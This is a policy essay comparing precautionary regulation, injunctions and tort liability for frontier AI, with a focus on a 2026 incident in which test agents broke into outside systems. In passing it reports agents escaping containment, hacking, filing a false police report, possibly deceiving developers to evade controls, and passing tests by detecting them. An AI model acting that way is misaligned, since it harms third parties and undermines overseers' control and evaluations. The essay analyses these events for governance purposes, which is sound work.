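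Arbel and colleagues accept that AI's benefits and costs are both uncertain, and conclude that governments should take a precautionary approach and regulate AI as a technology, not just its applications. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it applies to the benefits as well. Their case is strongest where the harm would be permanent and regulation would only delay the benefits.

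The argument for waiting when a harm might be irreversible could block any new technology, because even a tiny chance of a loss seems to justify waiting if the imagined loss is large enough. An opponent of any invention could describe some route to disaster, so there should be evidence that the route is realistic, as there now is for AI hacking. There should also be a reason to expect that waiting will teach people something that could change the decision.

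The greater difficulty is deciding when to stop waiting. In the example, the regulator learns everything after one period, but a real regulator could always ask for another test. A rule without a clear standard for approval could become a permanent ban, which in the example forgoes $9 billion.

One can support early action without opposing AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to respond before AI's risks and benefits are unmistakable, because by then "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

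### Risk without consent

Some people would object even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver pointed at a sleeping stranger, after putting $10 million in trust for the stranger's family. He has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire, and a bigger trust fund wouldn't change that. On this view, a developer's promise to pay if things go badly doesn't entitle it to expose people to a grave risk without their consent.

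A similar objection appears in the campaign to halt AI development. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund calls for a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future."

The usual reply is that all regulation permits some risk without individual consent, because nobody could drive if each person could veto every risk. A government that licenses a nuclear plant doesn't ask every neighbor, and a speed limit of 60 miles per hour allows some deaths that a limit of 20 would prevent.

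This reply defeats a demand for unanimous consent, but a more modest version of the objection remains. Most people on the road benefit from driving, impose similar risks on one another, and can vote for the politicians who set the speed limits. A frontier developer might endanger billions of people who had no influence over its decisions. This suggests that whoever decides how much grave risk to allow should answer to the people exposed to it. A legislature meets that condition much better than a company does, although Congress represents only about 4% of the people who would die in a human extinction.

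Even the modest version of the argument doesn't prove that AI needs a licensing agency, because the public could openly decide to accept the risk and rely on liability. That decision would have to rest on public consent, since the promise of compensation would not justify it by itself.

### Whether courts can act before harm

A supporter of liability could answer much of this by pointing out that courts can issue an injunction to stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone. If courts would reliably do so when a developer was about to risk a catastrophe, there would be less need for a regulator.

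A *preliminary injunction* applies while a case is awaiting trial. Federal courts generally require the plaintiff to show four things:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favors the order.
4. The order is in the public interest.

California's courts mainly weigh the first point against the harm that each side would suffer if the judge ruled for the other. Courts grant a *permanent injunction* only after the plaintiff has won, and usually only if there is a continuing threat that damages can't adequately remedy.

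Harm is irreparable when money can't compensate for it, so the law treats deaths and lasting damage as especially good reasons to act early. But courts usually want the harm to be likely. A 1% chance of a $5 trillion epidemic is an expected loss of $50 billion, yet a judge who asks whether the epidemic is likely will answer no. The likelihood test works well for a leaking dam but badly for a small chance of an enormous disaster.

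Narrow court orders are easier to obtain and enforce. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI cut off one ChatGPT user and ensure that he had not opened new accounts. A judge in such a case can examine one person's conduct and check whether the company has obeyed.

### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, asking for much more. They want the court to immediately bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also want it to stop AI systems from autonomously directing AI research (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*).

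Their only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under it, so an injunction is the natural remedy. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
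- developing AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or the use of property.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it harder for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But Amodei was talking about AI as a whole, and the plaintiffs have to connect the danger to what each defendant is about to do. The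 complaint also describes recent incidents, including an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show actual harm, but far less than the catastrophe that would justify a freeze.

The plaintiffs face several other obstacles, including the Unfair Competition Law's requirement that a private plaintiff have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's highest court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, provided the organization was protecting an existing mission and didn't divert the resources just to sue.

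A judge might also think that elected officials should make such a decision. OpenAI argued this in 2025 against a Hawaii resident who wanted a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company could demonstrate its safety measures. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff's article in Scientific American, reports that the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president.

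A preliminary injunction could also be too expensive for the nonprofits. California judges must generally require a plaintiff who wins one to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order proves mistaken. If a freeze cost the five companies $1 billion a month and the trial came a year later, the full bond would be $12 billion. The judge has some discretion over the amount, but here the nonprofits, rather than the companies, would be unable to pay for the harm they might cause.

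Even a complete victory would cover only five companies, and developers elsewhere could continue. Some of the same companies also face legal pressure not to slow down. A group of AI users has sued four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, alleging that their public agreement to slow down together breaks competition law, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

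No news outlet had reported a ruling or hearing in the nonprofits' case by December 5. State governments may have a better chance, because they generally don't have to show a financial loss of their own. On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court in Highlands County to halt OpenAI's model development, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the proposed order would bar new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models, but that pause had begun eight days earlier. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure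 that the models share human values.

To enforce any of these orders, a judge would have to decide how to measure a model's capability or values, who should test it, and when the company could proceed. A licensing agency would have to make the same decisions, but it could hire technical staff and apply its rules to every developer in its jurisdiction.

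## Rules made before harm compared with rules made after it

Only a legislature can create a licensing agency, and most of the stronger liability rules proposed for AI would also require legislation. Anyone who wants to wait for harm before regulating therefore has to assume that lawmakers will then act in time (premise 6). The Hugging Face break-in was a fairly easy test of that assumption, because it alarmed politicians in both parties and did too little damage to stop them from responding.

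### Congress after the break-in

Investigations began quickly. California officials answered questions at a legislative hearing on August 10, 20 days after OpenAI disclosed its role. On September 9, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions, due by October 1, and called its decision to keep testing "reckless," according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from the other party also sent questions.

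Legislation moved more slowly. In mid-September, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

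On September 29 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls: internal monitoring of models, a company team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of eventually turning these measures into law.

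At the Senate hearing the next day, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, asked Congress to require evaluations during development and internal use. Roll Call reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought the common law was flexible enough to handle AI agents, though he also wanted strict liability. Blumenthal pointed out that companies could stop being "morally bound" by the Accord. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

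On December 3 the companies agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

By December 5, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed neither a safety rule nor a liability rule in response to the break-in. It already had a bill to start from, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House in June and would require incident reports and independent audits. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, if that work posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But lawmakers still disagree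 about which ideas belong in a final law and whether it should override state rules, as WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports.

Congress had little time to legislate in 137 days, an election fell in the middle, and a law written in August might have been a bad one. The new Congress may do more. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On November 18, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

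AI developers didn't wait, though. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, to GPT-6.2 Astra by November. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September the lawmakers who wrote the first three state AI safety laws asked the companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, because the lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

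Slow lawmaking is a problem for liability as well, because a liability law passed after a catastrophe would do nothing to prevent it. Weil wants legislatures to establish strict liability and punitive damages early, since developers can't respond to a rule that courts might announce ten years later.

### Thalidomide and the 737 MAX

A West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects. Doctors traced the defects to the drug in 1961, and the company withdrew it that November. In October 1962 the United States passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barring its sale until the Food and Drug Administration had approved it.

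Thalidomide harmed few American children because the law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate. That requirement was itself a response to an accident. Congress passed the law in 1938, about nine months after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

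A regulator can act much faster if it already has the necessary powers, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. A Lion Air flight crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused an automated system to push the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines instructions for pilots but let the planes keep flying, although it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later.

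| Starting point | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths from the poisonous medicine, autumn 1937 | US drug safety law, June 1938 | About 9 months |
| Withdrawal of thalidomide, November 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | About 11 months |
| Withdrawal of thalidomide, November 1961 | Comprehensive West German drug law, August 1976 | Almost 15 years |
| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | US grounding, March 2019 | 135 days |
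| First 737 MAX crash, October 2018 | US law on aircraft certification, December 2020 | 26 months |
| OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | No federal law by December 5, 2026 | 137 days so far |

These intervals are hard to compare exactly, and the harm in July was much smaller than the others. Congress also had a head start in 1962, because Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill the year before for other reasons. Even so, the table gives little support to the idea that lawmakers usually act within weeks. The fastest response to the 737 MAX came from an agency using powers it already had, and it was still too slow to save the passengers on the second flight.

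Learning from accidents works well when each accident is limited, investigators can find its cause, and the technology stays similar enough for the lesson to apply to the next one. Lawmakers must also respond quickly compared with the time between accidents. Suppose accidents currently average one a year and lawmakers need two years to respond. If the rate stays constant, they should expect two more accidents before the new rule. If the rate doubles every six months as companies run more agents, they should expect about 11.

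Eleven incidents at $10 million each would cost $110 million, and waiting for a better rule might be worth that. But if each incident also had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of waiting would be about $11 billion.

### What existing rules require

A few governments already have rules for frontier AI. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). These developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could cause serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025).

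Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Victims can't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

SB 53 applies before a model's public release, since large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to O'Melveny. But the July break-in fell outside the law's duty to report incidents. Most kinds of critical safety incident in the law involve death or injury (Goodwin, 2025), and the break-in hurt nobody physically. One kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Someone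 could argue that the models did this in July, but a state emergency official said at the August hearing that the case "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported.

The other laws wouldn't have helped in July either.

| Law | Main requirements and dates | Application to the July 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports, since January 2026 | Covered the developer, but not this incident |
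| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027. Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent safety audits, from 2028 | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026. Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market |

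As Ramakrishnan notes, New York's definition of critical harm includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime, but it also requires mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. An incident like July's may or may not have to be reported, possibly depending on how the state interprets the law's broader definition of a safety incident. European rules might have covered any of the models that OpenAI already sold there, but probably not the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

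The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, which shows that even rules made in advance can take effect late. The delay matters less for frontier developers, whose main duties come from the Act's provisions on general-purpose models.

A somewhat broader reporting duty could have made a difference. An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. If California had required companies to report any such event within 15 days, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The state might have missed the event's significance, as OpenAI's own responders did, but it would have had a reason to ask whether OpenAI should run its next hacking test.

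OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach an outsider's security. This requirement would cover July's tests.

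The size of the penalty matters too. If a law required the $30 million monitoring from the earlier example and set a fine of $1 million per violation, a developer that skipped the monitoring would save money unless the state could prove at least 30 violations a year. European fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

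### Why liability can discourage investigation

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument for prior regulation is that liability alone gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Victims could use a developer's findings to show that its model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million to search its records for incidents that it missed. The search has a 20% chance of uncovering a break-in whose victim would otherwise never learn who was responsible. If the search uncovers it, the victim would win $200 million from the developer. The search would also help the developer prevent future accidents, saving it $30 million in expected damages. On average, the developer would spend $45 million to save $30 million, so it has a financial reason not to search, even if searching would prevent $300 million of harm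 to other people.

Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars have the same incentive, but regulators can order many of them to test their products and report dangers. AI developers face much less of this pressure. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because the developers employ so many of the people who could discover its risks. If those companies don't look for these risks, outsiders may not be able to.

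Some developers do look for harm their systems have caused. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs after July and found the intrusion into the Australian health portal, which the victim might never have traced. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies have motives beyond narrow self-interest, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. OpenAI also did its review after a public scandal, when concealment had become riskier.

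Liability can also distort a company's decisions after an accident by encouraging what economists call "gambling for resurrection." A developer worth $10 billion that expects to lose a $12 billion lawsuit faces bankruptcy. Suppose it could rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $15 billion and an 80% chance of causing another $10 billion accident. Before the lawsuit, this would have been a terrible gamble, but now the company has little left to lose, and a success would let it pay the judgment and survive.

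Replacing negligence with strict liability would fix only part of the problem, because evidence of carelessness could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would hurt the developer's case even more than before, because the victim would have to prove little else.

Ramakrishnan considers several ways to change liability. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that hadn't hired independent investigators. It could also make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had neglected such investigations or skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. These rules would give developers a reason to investigate, but they would still take effect only if somebody traced the harm and won a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

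A duty to investigate works more directly. In the example, the developer would search its records if it expected to pay more than $15 million for not doing so. A duty to report would then require it to disclose the results. The two duties should be combined, because a company that only has to report what it knows may choose not to investigate.

Auditors can check whether a company is really looking for risks. But under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may want to be hired again and so could be less independent. Ramakrishnan would give outside investigators legal powers so that they don't need a developer's permission.

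Reporting duties don't remove the fear of lawsuits, since victims may obtain the reports. Legislators could bar the use of a report as evidence while letting victims prove their case in other ways, though some victims would lose useful evidence. American aviation has a similar rule: pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations can avoid a penalty.

Weil's 2024 article doesn't discuss this problem, but parts of it suggest a reply. Strict liability would make internal documents about fault less important, though only to the extent that Ramakrishnan describes. Compulsory insurance is more promising, since insurers would want to see a developer's test results before agreeing to cover the developer. That would make investigation profitable, but insurers would need to know enough to ask for the right tests.

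### The case against prior rules

Weil's main objection to prior regulation is that regulators know less than developers. The rules that are clearly worthwhile are mostly ones that a liable developer would follow anyway, at least for harms it could pay for. Of the remaining rules, some will probably be too strict and others too lax. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so Weil argues that no rules short of a worldwide ban on systems above some level of capability could ensure safety.

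This is a good argument against telling developers exactly how to build a model. It is weaker against requiring them to run tests, report incidents and admit auditors, because a regulator can ask for information without already knowing the answer. Somebody still has to decide what to do about a worrying result, but the regulator will know more by then.

Rules can also become outdated. SB 53 missed the most important incident of its first year because legislators had pictured deaths and injuries. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after about two years developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth as many. The new model might fall below the law's computing threshold despite being just as dangerous. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but that adds work for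 a government already struggling to keep up.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law adapts better in some ways, because a court can consider each new case on its merits. Lobbyists also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

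Companies can benefit from stricter rules as well as weaker ones. OpenAI already pays for the kind of monitoring it wants California to require, and its competitors might find it harder to afford. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but lawmakers should ask who else would have to pay. The 737 MAX is also a warning about company involvement in regulation, because the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the plane.

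Compliance costs usually fall hardest on small companies. A $10 million annual cost is 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties, but the developer with the weakest containment may be a small one. A rule based on what a model can do would address that risk better than one based on revenue, though it would require someone to test small companies' models too.

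Strict rules might also drive AI development abroad. At the September hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. A government can impose conditions on any company that wants to sell to its citizens, wherever the company is based. Such conditions work less well for internal testing, which a company could move to another country while selling the finished model everywhere. Weil acknowledges that liability has the same weakness, because foreign courts may not enforce American judgments. A treaty might help with either approach, but Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's judgments.

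Finally, regulators may prevent accidents by preventing useful activity. Weil blames nuclear regulation, which Congress strengthened in 1974, for almost entirely stifling the growth of nuclear power. Nuclear plants have proved much safer than coal or gas plants, so if stricter rules led utilities to burn more coal, those rules may have caused deaths. High construction costs and cheap gas also held nuclear power back. Fewer new drugs reached the American market after the 1962 drug law, and economists still disagree about how much of the decline the law caused. An agency faces public anger if it approves a harmful product, but few people notice the patients who would have benefited from a drug it delayed.

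These drawbacks are good reasons to keep prior rules narrow. They are greatest for a general licensing system for AI and smallest for a duty to report that an agent has broken into someone's computers. A report might take a few employees a week to prepare, and it would delay a useful product only if it revealed a good reason for the delay.

### Combining tests with liability

The choice between prior regulation and liability is less stark if each deals with different harms. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome. But if tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

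A hypothetical developer worth $5 billion has a new system that might have two flaws. The first has a 1% chance of being present and would cause $1 trillion in damage, but a $100 million test would detect it. The second has a 10% chance of being present, would cause $1 billion in damage and would appear only in use. A $30 million design change would halve the chance of the second flaw.

- **Liability alone.** The test saves the developer at most 1% of its $5 billion, or $50 million, so it doesn't run the test. The design change saves it $50 million in expected damages, so it makes the change.
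- **Compulsory testing alone.** The test removes $10 billion of expected harm. The developer has no financial reason to change the design, because it wouldn't pay for the smaller accident.
- **Both.** The developer runs the test and makes the change.

Testing removes the harm that the developer could never pay for, leaving liability to handle the harm it can pay for. This example combines regulation and liability because the harms differ, whereas Shavell's model combines them because companies differ.

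The result depends on the test being cheap and accurate. If it caught the larger flaw only half the time, $5 billion of expected harm would remain, and liability would reduce that very little. A capable model might also pass because it detects that it is being tested.

July's events also show that a test can itself cause an accident. A law that required more hacking tests without setting standards for isolating the models could have increased the risk. Rules on testing therefore need to cover how developers run tests as well as which ones they run.

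### Whether tort law should be central

In 2024 the legal website Lawfare published both sides of a dispute over how much to rely on tort law to handle AI risks. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in May that tort law should be subsidiary to regulation. In one of their examples, which closely anticipated the events of July 2026, researchers testing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the developer could be liable under existing law.

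But they also thought tort law would often fail. Besides the problems of proof and ability to pay, courts sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because unlimited liability seems unfair. Some harms, such as election interference, don't fit easily into a lawsuit over an injury. And because most cases settle, judges get few chances to clarify the law.

Weil replied in August that liability should be the centerpiece, with legislatures fixing many of the weaknesses that van der Merwe and colleagues identified. He also argued that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because, by the time of a trial, a particular system has failed in a particular way, which is evidence of how risky the system was to deploy.

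Yet Weil accepts that liability can't cover everything. If Meta published a model whose methods helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then became less careful under competitive pressure, nobody harmed by OpenAI's system could plausibly sue Meta. He therefore thinks some direct regulation of openly released models may be justified. He also sees a case for security rules and government help to protect frontier models from foreign hackers, since a company may be unable to stop them however much it expects to pay in damages.

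The two sides therefore agree that governments need both tools, but disagree about which one governments should mainly rely on. Weil's point about juries is probably his best argument, but Ramakrishnan's 2026 article weakens it. A jury knows more than a regulator did only if someone has discovered what went wrong, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer a reason not to find out. An audit or incident report made before the trial would give the jury better evidence.

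In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged and detailed rules might be premature. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging and that prior regulation is urgently needed. Weil could answer that regulators still don't know how to make these systems safe, but that is also a reason to require developers to find out and report what they learn. Liability alone gives them too little incentive to do so.
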